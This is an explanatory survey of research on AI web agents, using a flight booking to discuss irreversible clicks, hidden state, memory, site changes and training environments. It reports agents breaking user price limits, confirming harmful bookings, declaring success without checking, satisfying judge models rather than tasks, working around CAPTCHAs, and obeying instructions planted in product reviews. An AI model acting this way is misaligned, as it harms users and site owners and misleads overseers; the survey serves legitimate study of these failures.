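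Aiming is probably not the main obstacle on most websites. GPT-6 Astra scored 13 points lower than the largest NorthCUA model on ScreenSpot-Pro, but only 2.3 points lower on WebArena Verified, where agents could refer to page elements instead of aiming at them. Yang and colleagues reviewed 100 failed attempts by their own screenshot-based agents and attributed 13 to errors in clicking or other interaction and 27 to poor reasoning or missing knowledge, such as forgetting one of several requirements. When booking the flight, an agent like theirs may be more likely to overlook "nonstop" than to miss the "Search" button.

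### One click can buy the wrong ticket

A small action space doesn't limit the damage a single action can do. An agent that types the wrong city can correct the text, but if it clicks "Pay" for a nonrefundable ticket, the "go back" tool only returns it to the previous page and doesn't undo the purchase. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) argues that current agents treat "Confirm Delete" much like "Next" because nothing in their design separates actions they can undo from those they can't.

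A reward of 0 or 1 does little to teach the difference. Suppose an agent on the payment page has a probability q of having chosen the right flight. Paying earns an expected reward of q, while stopping earns 0, so paying is always at least as good. If a wrong purchase instead costs a penalty L, paying has the higher expected reward only when

q − (1 − q)L > 0, or q > L / (1 + L)

With L = 1, the agent should pay if it is more than 50 percent sure it has the right flight, and with L = 9, if it is more than 90 percent sure. But under the higher penalty, an agent that is rarely 90 percent sure will learn to stop at the payment page, even when the flight is right.

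*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice a reason to stop before an irreversible click. In one of its 600 scenarios, the agent has to book a spa session for a woman. One page shows that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C, and another shows that the session is in a 40°C hot tub. Each page is harmless alone, and the harm occurs only if the agent confirms the booking.

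General-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 confirmed the harmful booking in 17.5 to 91.6 percent of runs, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before acting. When the user's instruction stated the danger, the range fell to 1.1–22.0 percent. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed at most 3.6 percent of the harmful bookings, but several also left harmless work unfinished. Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed none of the harmful bookings and completed 78 percent of the harmless ones.

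Zhou and colleagues also replaced the safety limits in some scenarios with limits such as a maximum price of £250. When the limit appeared only on a page, a DeepSeek model broke it in 93 percent of runs with reasoning and in every run without. When the user stated the limit, the model still broke it in 38.5 percent of runs with reasoning and 61.0 percent without. An agent might respect the $250 limit more often in the flight booking, because the user states it in the original request. But a baggage fee added on a later page could push the total over the limit, and the agent would have to check the new total against the limit before paying.

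Asking the agent to check its own work helps only a little. Zhou and colleagues paused a DeepSeek model on the final review page and asked it whether the action should go ahead. Harmful confirmations fell by 5 percentage points without reasoning and by 12 with it. The model objected much less often when it had read the important fact several pages earlier. A general instruction to look for anything unsafe before acting worked better, reducing harmful confirmations by about 22 points. Even so, the rate was still 28 percent with reasoning and 56 percent without.

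Yang and colleagues recommend asking a person to confirm important actions or restricting the websites that an agent can use. For a flight booking, one confirmation before payment would interrupt the traveller once in twenty or more actions. The traveller would need to see the date, the number of stops and the full price, since a prompt that said only "Proceed?" would leave them with less information than the agent has.

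The software must also recognize which click needs approval. In a coordinate design, "Next" and "Pay" are both clicks at a point, so a rule based on the type of action can't distinguish them. The software could look up the element under the point before clicking, as Yang and colleagues' system already does to describe the result to the agent. This would catch a button labelled "Pay now", but might miss one labelled "Continue" that also charges the card.

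Confirmation is less practical during training, when an agent makes thousands of attempts. *TClone* (2026) points out that ordinary desktops don't distinguish trial actions from final ones, so an agent exploring several options at once could submit several forms for real.

Hard limits work even if nobody is watching. A developer could block every website except the airline's, or give the agent a payment card with a $250 limit. The card would stop an agent from buying a $300 ticket, but not from buying a $212 ticket for the wrong day.

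## What can the agent not see, and how far does memory make up for it?

Before an agent clicks "Pay" for a flight, it needs information that the page may not show, such as whether the fare is still $212, whether the nonstop filter took effect, and whether an earlier click already made a booking. Researchers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which separates the true state of the world from what the agent observes.

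### The parts of the model

Lobo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STRUCTUREDAGENT*, take their definition from Kaelbling and colleagues (1998). Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, list the link between states and observations as a separate part. Combined, the two versions have eight parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the flight booking |
|---|---|---|
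| S | All possible states | The airline's seats, fares and reservations, and the full contents of every open tab |
| A | All possible actions | Clicks, typing and the other browser tools |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and action | "Reserve" usually creates a reservation, but the click may fail or another customer may take the seat |
| R | The reward | 1 for exactly one correct booking, otherwise 0 |
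| O | All possible observations | Every screenshot, page address and message the agent could receive |
| Z | The probability of each observation, given the state | A sold-out flight may still show $212 on a page that loaded five minutes ago |
| p₀ | The probability of each starting state | The fares and seats on offer when the search form opens |
| γ | The discount factor | 1, so a later reward counts in full |

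"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The full state has this property, but a screenshot does not. For example, identical results pages can lead to different outcomes depending on whether the agent has already booked the flight in another tab.

Researchers disagree about whether the transition function T should allow for chance. In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that each action has a single definite result, which is reasonable for a practice site with one user. Lobo and Shen and their colleagues allow for chance, which fits a real airline better because other customers change the database while the agent is working.

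The agent can't base its choices on the state, so it uses its history, which consists of the instruction and its past observations and actions. A language model reads this history as text and writes the next action.

### What is hidden

The agent may have to scroll down to find the cheapest fare, or switch tabs to reread the baggage rules. *Tactile* (2026) notes that even for the visible part of the page, screenshots usually don't record whether a control is enabled, selected or ready to receive typing. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traced 88 of 335 failures to a picture of the screen that no longer matched the live one. The agent might not know, for example, that a pop-up was covering a button. One phone agent tried to tap item 70 on a screen with only 66 items.

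The agent may also lose a fact it saw earlier. A single web page can exceed 20,000 tokens, according to Lobo and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues found that the screenshots from a 30-step attempt can overflow a context of 64,000 tokens. Developers therefore discard older pages. When the agent reaches the payment page, it may no longer have the list of fares that showed $212 was the cheapest.

Facts on the airline's server, such as the number of seats left at $212, may never reach the browser. The site may hold a fare for several minutes without showing when the hold ends.

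Finally, the agent may not know whether its last action worked. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a system that reports success when it has delivered a click to the right window. It takes a screenshot 0.8 seconds later for the model to judge the effect, but an airline's server may need longer than that to confirm a reservation. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) found that agents working through a screen often declared success without checking that the change had been saved.

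Some failures that look like partial observability happen because the agent overlooks information on the page. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the agent had to find the closest five-star dentist to zip code 98011. The site instead searched around Quincy, Washington, and showed that location on the results page. The agent still reported the closest dentist in Quincy as the answer.

### Did the booking go through?

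A belief, in this setting, is a probability for each possible state. After taking action a and observing o, the agent would update its belief b with

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each new state s′ before the agent looks at the page. Z then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

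Suppose the agent clicks "Reserve" and nothing visible changes. Clicks register 90 percent of the time, and a registered click leaves the page unchanged 30 percent of the time. A click that doesn't register always leaves the page unchanged. The probability that the booking went through is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.27 / 0.37, or about 73 percent

The agent could now stop, click again or open the traveller's list of trips. In the next table, we assume that every registered click creates a separate booking and that the list is accurate.

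| Next move | No booking | One booking | Two bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and report success | 27.0% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Click "Reserve" again | 2.7% | 31.6% | 65.7% |
| Open the list, and click again only if the booking is missing | 2.7% | 97.3% | 0% |

Opening the list is worth a step. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* similarly recommends trying small exploratory actions, such as hovering or scrolling, before committing to an action, and treating a failed action as information about the site.

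The agent will learn to open the list before clicking again only if the reward favors doing so. If a program check accepts any matching reservation, even when there are two, clicking again without looking succeeds 97.3 percent of the time, the same rate as opening the list first, and takes fewer steps. If the check requires exactly one new reservation, clicking again without looking succeeds only 31.6 percent of the time.

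The list can also be out of date. If it omits a new booking 5 percent of the time, a booking that isn't on the list still has a 12 percent chance of having gone through. Waiting and reloading the list would then be safer than clicking right away.

The language-model agents in these trials choose an action directly from the text of their history, without explicitly calculating such probabilities. What they can infer therefore depends on what that text contains.

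### What memory and feedback can recover

Yang and colleagues give their agent a written memory. At each step, the agent receives its own earlier reasoning and actions, but only the latest screenshot. If it wrote "the cheapest nonstop flight is $212" on the results page, it can still read that sentence on the payment page.

The software writes a short message about each action by comparing the page address, number of tabs, scroll position and active text field before and after the action. It can report that a click caused "no visible navigation", or that a field contains "New York, NY" instead of the text the agent typed. After a failed "Reserve" click, this message would help the agent notice that something was wrong, but it couldn't confirm whether the airline had recorded a booking.

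To measure how much each part helps, Yang and colleagues trained versions of the agent that each differed in one feature and compared them with an agent trained on attempts of up to 15 steps.

| Version | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-step baseline | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Without past reasoning | 55.5% (−14.6) | 41.3% (−23.7) | 54.7% (−8.6) |
| Without text feedback | 64.9% (−5.2) | 57.0% (−8.0) | 56.7% (−6.6) |
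| With the last two screenshots | 68.2% (−1.9) | 65.3% (+0.3) | 59.3% (−4.0) |

Removing past reasoning hurt performance by far the most. Yang and colleagues suggest that without it, the agent has to plan from scratch at every step. The resulting losses on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web are much too large to be due to chance. The smaller losses from removing feedback are each less certain, especially on DeepShop, which has 150 tasks, but performance fell on all three tests.

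The experiment may exaggerate both effects. Every version started from the same model, which had learned during imitation to use past reasoning and feedback. Removing either one also gave that model unfamiliar input. An agent trained from the beginning without them might cope better.

Adding a second screenshot did not consistently improve performance, and it increased training compute from about 240 to 400 GPU hours. This suggests that the agent's notes already contained most of what it needed from earlier pages. A screenshot also includes menus and advertisements, whereas a note can record just the fare.

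Reinforcement learning seems to have improved the notes. Over 80 rounds of training, the share of steps in which the agent summarized its earlier attempts rose from 14.5 to 21.4 percent, and the average length of those responses grew from 332 to 542 tokens. These figures are approximate because Yang and colleagues identified the summaries by searching for phrases such as "I've tried".

Lobo and colleagues give their agent a more structured memory, a tree of goals and alternative strategies with short summaries of what it has seen. The agent completed about 53 percent of 630 *WebArena* tasks, compared with 46 percent for the strongest rival. Its success rate was 15 points higher on shopping tasks but about a point lower on map and software-project tasks. The overall gain can't be attributed to memory alone, because the tree also lets the agent abandon a failed plan and try another.

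Much of the problem therefore comes from how developers design the agent. They decide which facts to keep, what the browser returns after each action and how much of the page the agent can read. *Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) tested whether agents would repeat work after a crash, and a change in the agent's design reversed the result. Abrich works for OpenAdapt.AI, which develops the protective software used in the test.

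Each agent had to save two records. After it saved the first, the researchers' system killed the process and erased the agent's memory. In the original experiment, agents without the protective software saved a duplicate in 10 of 16 runs with one model and 11 of 16 with another. Abrich later retracted the comparison because those agents had seen only the page's buttons, form fields and links, not its text, and often had no way to see that the first record already existed.

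In the rerun, the agents could read the page text and keep notes. None of the 32 runs produced a duplicate, with or without the protective software. In 20 runs, the saved record was in the text of the first page after the restart, and in the other 12 the agent found it by opening a list or search page. Six inputs changed between the experiments, so Abrich can't say which one made the difference. The page text is the most likely explanation, since the crash still erased the notes.

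Telling the original agents to search before saving was a poor substitute. The number of runs with duplicates fell to 5 of 16 for each model, but mostly because agents lost records or failed to finish. Telling an agent to check for an existing booking helps only if the agent can see the booking when it looks.

### What memory cannot recover

Abrich also gives a formal version of the problem. Let Y be whether the task succeeded, O the screenshot and S the state of the visible part of the page. If the fact that decides success lies elsewhere, then

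I(Y; O | S) = 0

The left side is mutual information, which measures how much O reduces uncertainty about Y when S is already known. A value of zero means studying the screenshot more closely can't settle the question. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the deciding fact is not on the page. Pages can still be useful evidence. A confirmation page makes a reservation much more likely, even though it doesn't prove there is only one.

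In a test on desktop software, Abrich trained a small model to detect failed attempts from the first and last screenshots. Using two screenshots instead of one raised its AUROC score from 0.63 to 0.79 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on four applications it hadn't trained on. The model still missed about 45 percent of the failures because they involved files, mail folders or settings that the screenshots didn't show.

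Before-and-after pictures helped this checker, but a second screenshot barely helped Yang and colleagues' agent. This may be because the agent already had written notes and a message about what each action had changed.

Abrich lists three cases in which an agent may lack the information it needs even if it can read the whole page. The server may save a change after the agent has checked, another worker may be doing the same job, or the saved record may not appear in any list or search result. The second case could occur in a flight booking if the traveller and an assistant both asked agents to buy the ticket. Abrich recommends keeping a permanent log of attempted changes and looking up each record by a unique identifier. A log would show that the agent had pressed "Reserve" before a crash, but the airline would still have to confirm whether the booking went through.

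A changing fare is a different problem, because the agent can remember a fare correctly after it has changed. Suppose the $212 fare has a 1 percent chance of changing each minute, and the agent takes six minutes to get from the results page to payment. The chance that the fare changes in that time is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6 percent. If the agent rereads the total ten seconds before paying, the chance of a change after that is under 0.2 percent.

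The agent can reduce the risk of losing a fare by checking prices again, but it can't learn from memory what another customer is about to do. If the last $212 seat sells during the final click, an agent that made every choice correctly may still fail. An airline can remove most of this uncertainty by holding the fare and telling the agent when the hold expires.

### Predicting a result before acting

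Some agents try to avoid mistakes by predicting what an action will do. They use a world model, which predicts the next page from the current page and a proposed action. The agent proposes several actions, the world model describes the likely result of each, and a judge model picks the most promising one.

This helps only if the predictions distinguish between the actions. Most of a web page stays the same after a click, so a prediction that copies the current page can look accurate while missing the important change. To address this, *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trained a model to describe the result of an action. A judge then compared the description with two real pages, one produced by that action and one by a different action. The model earned a reward if the judge identified the right page.

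The judge succeeded 80.8 percent of the time with these descriptions and 74.5 percent with those from WebDreamer, an earlier world model. It did no better than guessing with untrained GPT-4o (49.4 percent) or with a model trained on the same data to reproduce the whole page (47.8 percent).

The same project then tested GPT-4o on WebArena-Lite, which completed 13.9 percent of tasks when it proposed one action at a time, 21.8 percent when it chose among five, and 28.5 percent when it was also given the predicted results. More than half of the total gain came from considering alternatives. The remaining 6.7 points amount to 11 of 165 tasks and could partly be due to chance.

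In Shen and colleagues' method, if the judge rejects every predicted result, it sends its reasons back to the agent, which then proposes something else. The method succeeded on 24.5 percent of 233 VisualWebArena tasks, compared with 22.7 percent for WebDreamer, and on 16.0 percent of Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 14.7 percent. Each gain is about four tasks, too few to be convincing on its own. The method also did better in smaller tests with two other models.

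Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, found that even perfect predictions of what an action will do add little. They saved the state of a computer, tried each proposed action, took a screenshot of the result and restored the saved state. The judge then chose an action after seeing the real outcomes. Nobody could do this on an airline's live site, but it shows roughly how much a perfect world model could help.

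When the agent had no written tutorial for the task, seeing real screenshots two steps ahead raised its success rate on 360 desktop tasks from 43.8 to 48.0 percent with a 15-step limit and from 47.4 to 50.6 percent with a 50-step limit. WebDreamer's written predictions produced no improvement. With a tutorial for each task, the agent reached 51.7 and 57.4 percent under the same two limits without any predictions, and the future screenshots added no significant gain.

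A review of 2,116 failed attempts suggests why. The most common problem was that the agent couldn't tell whether the task was finished, even with the real outcome in view. The judge also had trouble recognizing progress, and often chose to repeat an action that had already failed. Nguyen and colleagues used another model to classify the failures, so some may be misclassified. They also tested only Qwen models, and others might make better use of the screenshots.

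For the flight booking, predicting the next page could help the agent recognize that "Continue" will charge the card. The agent would also know what to expect after clicking "Reserve", so it could investigate if the page didn't change. But the prediction comes from what the agent has already seen and what the model knows about websites in general, so it can't show whether a particular seat is still available.

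### Does hidden state rule out reinforcement learning?

GRPO doesn't require the agent to see the full state, although some of the simplest reinforcement learning methods do. Its formula uses the probability of each token given the context, rather than given the true state. The context can include everything the agent has seen and done, so training can improve a policy that works from this history.

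POMDP theory supports this. An agent with a correct belief needs nothing else from its history to choose well, so a POMDP is equivalent to a fully observed problem in which the belief is the state. Finding the best possible policy can still be intractable because the number of possible histories grows quickly, but developers only need a policy that completes more tasks than the last one.

In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league in StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, although both games hide much of what the opponent is doing. Both systems used reinforcement learning and networks with memory, but they practised in fast simulators for far longer than any web agent could practise on a live airline site. Yang and colleagues' training on live sites is closer to the flight booking, and it worked despite the hidden state.

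Hidden events make the reward less reliable. If another customer takes the seat the agent is trying to book, training penalizes the good decisions in that attempt. Like random errors in a program check, this mostly slows learning.

A greater risk is that training leaves out the situations in which the agent needs to check the page again. An agent that practises only on copies of websites with fixed fares, such as those of Garg and colleagues, gains nothing by rereading the total before paying. To teach it to check again, a developer would have to make some fares rise between the results page and payment, and make some "Reserve" clicks succeed without changing the page.

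## What happens when websites change, break or mislead?

A live website can differ from the site an agent practised on. A fare may rise before payment, the airline may redesign its search form, its server may return an error, or a cookie banner may cover the page. Most of these problems affect both training and the finished agent, but to different degrees.

| Problem | In the flight booking | Harm to training | Harm in use |
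|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign | The date field moves or turns into a calendar | Recorded attempts show pages that no longer exist | Habits tied to the old layout fail |
| Changing content | The $212 fare sells out, or 12 March passes | Stored answers and dated tasks expire | Small, if the agent rereads the page |
| Technical fault | The results page shows an error | Correct actions earn a reward of 0 | The agent may give up |
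| Pop-up or CAPTCHA | A banner covers the form, or a puzzle asks visitors to prove they are human | On live sites, many attempts end before they get going | The agent gets stuck or goes elsewhere |
| Misleading page | A false message tells the visitor to click | The agent can learn to obey it if the check ignores the damage | The agent acts against the user's interests |

Tests on live websites lose many tasks to blocking and site changes. In experiments for *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of practice sites, bot detection blocked about 38 percent of Online-Mind2Web tasks, and website changes had made 22 percent of WebVoyager tasks out of date. The blocking rate depends on how researchers connect to the sites. In *Fara-1.5*, a paper on Microsoft's web agents, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a browser-hosting service that reduces blocking. If a site still blocked a task, they repeated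 it without the service.

### Redesigns

A small redesign can disrupt a learned routine. According to *SKILL.nb* (2026), users of version 15.7 of GitLab, a site for software projects, opened a project's history by clicking the number of saved changes. Version 16.11 had a separate "History" button, which had moved by version 18.9.

To measure the effect of such changes, Ishmam and Marino built six versions each of their imitation encyclopedia, news site and shop, modelled on web design from different periods. Some of the oldest pages have the search box at the bottom. Version 5 is modern and cluttered, with icons instead of words and pop-up advertisements, and version 6 is mostly clean and minimal. The content and the 231 tasks stay the same, so differences in success come from the design.

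A 4-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate attempts recorded on different versions. The table gives its success rates on about a hundred test tasks per version.

| Versions used in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
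| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on version 1 alone raised the model's success rate by 1 point on that version but lowered it by 9 points on version 5, to about half of what it was before training. Training on five versions raised success on every version, including version 6, which the model was not trained on. The gap between the model's best and worst versions was then 2 points, compared with 13 after training on version 1 alone. Training on five versions also used about five times as many recordings, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

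Recording every task again after each redesign would be slow. Ishmam and Marino instead had a person correct a written plan for each task on one version, and a teacher model then followed the plan on all six versions. A plan such as "find the article and note its date" still works after a redesign that might break a recorded click. The recordings included the teacher's reasoning, plans and notes along with its actions. On version 6, a model trained on all of these succeeded 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 23.3 percent for one trained on the actions alone.

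The order of training mattered too. Models trained on version 6 and then on version 1 got worse at version 6, so a developer who retrains an agent after a redesign should probably keep some older layouts in the training data.

All of this training used imitation learning. Reinforcement learning on a single layout could narrow an agent in the same way, because a shortcut that works only on that layout would still earn full reward. Ishmam and Marino didn't test this.

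### Errors and slow pages

*SkillShift-Bench* (2026) tests redesigns and faults separately because a redesign changes how the agent finds a control, while a fault changes whether the control works. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) focused on faults. They placed a program between the agent and the website that could delay a page or replace it with an error message, and ran three existing tests with and without the faults. They then repeated the runs with the agent instructed to refresh the page after an error.

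| Test | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WebArena* | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| *REAL* | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

Network errors cut success by 70 to 95 percent, and server errors by 28 to 58 percent. On *WebArena*, network errors shortened the agent's average attempt from 12.6 steps to about 3, because the agent immediately declared the task impossible. WebVoyager's agent coped better with server errors, probably because its software sends it to Google when a page fails.

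The instruction to refresh solved most of the problem on WebVoyager, some of it on WebArena and very little on REAL. The WebVoyager result is uncertain because Kara and colleagues, in their discussion, give a much smaller gain for server errors than these success rates imply. All the agents in the table used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may recover more often without being told to refresh.

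Training can also help agents recover from faults. In the journal version of *WAREX* (2026), Kara and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of such recoveries, and its recovery rate rose by 88.9 percent in relative terms. The abstract doesn't give the starting rate, so the rise could have been, for example, from 9 to 17 percent or from 45 to 85 percent.

Refreshing the page is also not always safe. It is harmless while the flight results are loading, but after a click on "Reserve" it could submit the order twice.

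Website faults make the reward less reliable during training. If each step of a twenty-step booking has a 1 percent chance of a page error that ends the attempt, about 18 percent of attempts will fail for that reason alone. Amazon says developers need to decide when to mark an attempt as invalid instead of failed. Discarding invalid attempts avoids penalizing correct actions, but if developers discard every attempt that hits a fault, the agent never practises recovering from one. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the attempts in which refreshing the page could have fixed the problem.

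### CAPTCHAs, banners and remembered addresses

In *BROWSERARENA*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) looked for recurring failures on the live web. They asked people to submit tasks, compare two agents' attempts and mark the steps that went wrong. From 109 usable comparisons, they chose three failures to study further: CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners and going directly to a web address.

One set of 220 tasks sent agents to Expedia, a travel site that reliably stopped them with a CAPTCHA. Most models tried a direct link, a Google search or a new tab. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most likely to switch to another website, while o4-mini tried the widest range of workarounds, including archived copies of pages. An archived page might describe a hotel, but it can't show today's fares or accept a booking. Expedia also uses CAPTCHAs to keep programs out, so a workaround may defeat the site owner's purpose.

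The second follow-up used 80 tasks on the BBC's website, where a privacy banner covers part of the page. DeepSeek-R1, the only model without access to screenshots, never detected the banner, yet it marked tasks as complete more often than any other model. Anupam and colleagues say it misled users. That criticism may be too harsh for some tasks, because R1 received a list of the page's elements, which might have let it read the headlines behind the banner. On a booking form, though, a banner can intercept a click, and an agent that hasn't detected the banner may keep clicking the same button.

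Direct navigation means going to an address the model remembers instead of searching for one. This can take longer if the site is harder to use than those a search would have found, and the address may no longer exist. In the follow-up, however, agents answering 100 trivia questions usually searched first and rarely went straight to an address. The result may not apply to booking a flight, since a model is more likely to remember an airline's address than the address of a page that answers a trivia question.

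All the models ran in the same agent software. Anupam and colleagues caution that the failures may depend on that software and that a different network connection might trigger fewer CAPTCHAs.

### Are agents less brittle than scripts?

Companies have long automated websites with scripts, programs that follow fixed steps such as "click the element named submit-btn". If a redesign renames the button, the script stops. An agent reads the page each time and can look for whatever now serves as the "Submit" button, so supporters expect agents to keep working after changes that break a script. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) reports that its agent recovered from 67 percent of errors that would have stopped a script.

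The results on different site versions give this argument some support. Without training, the 4-billion-parameter model's success varied by less than 5 points across six very different designs. A script written for one of them would probably fail on most of the others. But training the model on one version removed much of that advantage. Consistency also depended on how the model read the page. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model's success varied by about 7 points across the versions when it read page code, but by about 19 when it saw screenshots with numbered elements.

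A script can be much better than an agent on a site that stays the same. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) compared the two at downloading reports for 69 patients from a medical laboratory's website. They ran everything twice, a week apart.

| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in choosing reports | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
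| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The agent's results also varied more between the two rounds. It used a small, cheap model. A stronger one might have been more accurate but would probably have cost more.

The cost difference is about 16 cents per report. If a redesign broke the script and the repair cost $200, the script would still be cheaper for a clinic that downloaded more than about 1,300 reports between redesigns. But nobody would write and maintain three scripts for a traveller who books three flights a year with three airlines, so the agent's main advantage there is that it can use a site that has no script.

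Scripts may also fail more safely than agents. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) proposes having a language model write a fixed script once, then running the script without the model. It argues that big redesigns happen only once or twice a year and that a script halts when it can't find a button. An agent may carry on and do something harmful. The argument about halting is convincing for payments, though a script won't halt if it finds the right button on the wrong page. The claim about how often sites change is weaker, because companies also test different designs on different visitors. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists such tests, along with translations, pop-ups and slow connections, among the ordinary variations that can disrupt both scripts and agents.

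A direct test would run a script and an agent on the same site before and after a redesign. But Schulz and colleagues' site didn't change, and Ishmam and Marino didn't test scripts. The available evidence suggests that agents cope better with unfamiliar layouts, while scripts are more accurate and cheaper on familiar ones. Agents don't have a clear advantage in handling faults, since a programmer can add a few lines of code to make a script retry a failed page.

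### Where should an agent practise?

On a practice site, the developer can reset every attempt and check the site's records, as Garg and colleagues' copies allow. The risk is that the agent learns habits that work only on the copy. Amazon gives five requirements for a good practice site:

- **Realism.** The page code, layout and behavior should be close enough to the open web for skills to carry over.
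- **Room to explore.** If most buttons do nothing, the agent learns one correct path and fails when anything unexpected happens.
- **Varied data.** The site needs many entries and layouts, because agents easily overfit.
- **Correct checks.** Training will exploit a check that passes unfinished work.
- **Stability.** Timeouts and faulty resets make training unstable.

Accurate copies of websites are hard to build automatically. A coding agent can now build a working copy from screenshots, as in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), but the copy isn't identical to the original. When the *WebHarbor* team reviewed 26 such sites, 13 had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that didn't respond. The team's 57 members then spent about five months building and correcting 153 sites with coding agents. Each site went through two or three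 rounds of human review, of an hour or two each.

Live sites are realistic by definition, and Yang and colleagues' OpenWebRL shows that an agent can learn on them. But training on them is slow, and mistakes have real consequences. *Weblica* (2026) says that timeouts and bot detection made Bai and colleagues' live training unstable and hard to reproduce. An agent also can't buy thousands of tickets for practice, so live training tends to consist of looking up information.

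*WebHarbor* contains the closest comparison of the two approaches. Its researchers took the same 4-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues had trained by imitation and applied nearly the same reinforcement learning method, but on practice sites instead of live ones.

| Training | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | *WebArena* (practice) | *WebHarbor* test (practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
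| Imitation only | 60.2% | 47.0% | 26.1% | 29.1% |
| Then reinforcement learning on live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% | 20.4% | 19.7% |
| Then reinforcement learning on practice sites | 81.2% | 70.4% | 28.8% | 30.0% |

The agent trained on practice sites improved by more than 20 points on both live tests, which is strong evidence that the skills carried over. It's less clear that practice sites are better than live ones for training. *WebHarbor* takes the other agents' live scores from earlier tests by Yang and colleagues, and it leaves out attempts that websites had blocked. The agent had also practised on copies of most of the Online-Mind2Web sites, but not of the WebVoyager sites.

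The agent improved surprisingly little on *WebHarbor*'s own test. Its gain over imitation was 0.9 points when a program checked the results and 6 points when a judge model did. The training reward came from another judge model, which looked at the final answer. So the agent may have become better at satisfying judge models than at completing the tasks, though with 306 test tasks the difference could partly be chance.

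Awadallah and colleagues found similar transfer with imitation learning. They built replicas of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub, and recorded successful attempts on them. A model trained with these recordings completed 83.4 percent of tasks on the four live sites, compared with 73.4 percent for a model trained only on unrelated sites. The model trained with the recordings also had more training data, which may account for some of the gain.

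No trial here measures whether practice at booking improves booking on live sites. *WebHarbor* includes 448 tasks that involve bookings or other transactions, but live tests rarely involve logging in or buying. Of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks that were valid for all three agents in the table, 128 involved only finding information. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), agents trained on synthetic sites with verified tasks scored 6 to 17 points higher on three outside tests than agents trained on unverified tasks, but those tests also ran on practice sites.

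Training on practice sites did help with transactions on other practice sites. On *WebArena*'s transaction tasks, the agent trained on practice sites scored 21 points higher than the one trained on live sites. The agent trained on live sites did worse on *WebArena* as a whole than it had before reinforcement learning, perhaps because its training was mostly searching for information.

A learned simulator replaces the website. Ding and colleagues trained a language model as a world model, which predicted the pages the agent practised on. A model also judged whether each simulated attempt had succeeded. In about half of the training attempts, they used recordings from real sites instead.

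This raised the agent's success rate on *WebArena* from 15.8 to 31.0 percent, and its average on 13 live sites from about 28 to 35 percent. When an untrained language model replaced the trained simulator, the live average was 28.6 percent, almost no improvement.

The simulator's mistakes limit how long an attempt can be. About 36 percent of actions opened a new page, and the simulator's prediction was completely wrong for 12 percent of those. If such errors are independent, about 80 percent of five-step attempts contain none, but only about 41 percent of twenty-step attempts do. Ding and colleagues got the best results with four or five steps. When they trained the agent on simulated attempts alone, it did worse than it had after imitation.

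A flight booking takes at least twenty actions, so an agent could practise only part of it at a time in the simulator. The simulator also has no database and predicts each page from the current one, so it might show a fare of $212 on the results page and a different price two pages later, with no record of which is correct. It could still be a cheap way to teach the agent to use a calendar or close a banner, but the developer would need a practice site to check whether the agent had found the lowest fare.

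### Pages that mislead

Some pages are designed to make an agent act against its user. When Kara and colleagues added a pop-up offering a fake prize, all three models they tested clicked it in the great majority of tasks, and some then tried to continue their work on the unrelated site that opened. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) cites earlier research in which hostile pop-ups attracted most agents' clicks and cut task success by nearly half. Agents also follow instructions hidden in ordinary content. In *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues planted instructions in places such as product reviews on a practice shop, and agents based on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash carried them out in roughly two-fifths to two-thirds of runs, depending on the model and software. Attacks that harmed the user succeeded about half the time and usually didn't disrupt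 the requested task, so a reward based only on that task would often miss the harm. These experiments don't show how often agents fall for milder, ordinary sales tactics, such as insurance that a customer has to decline.

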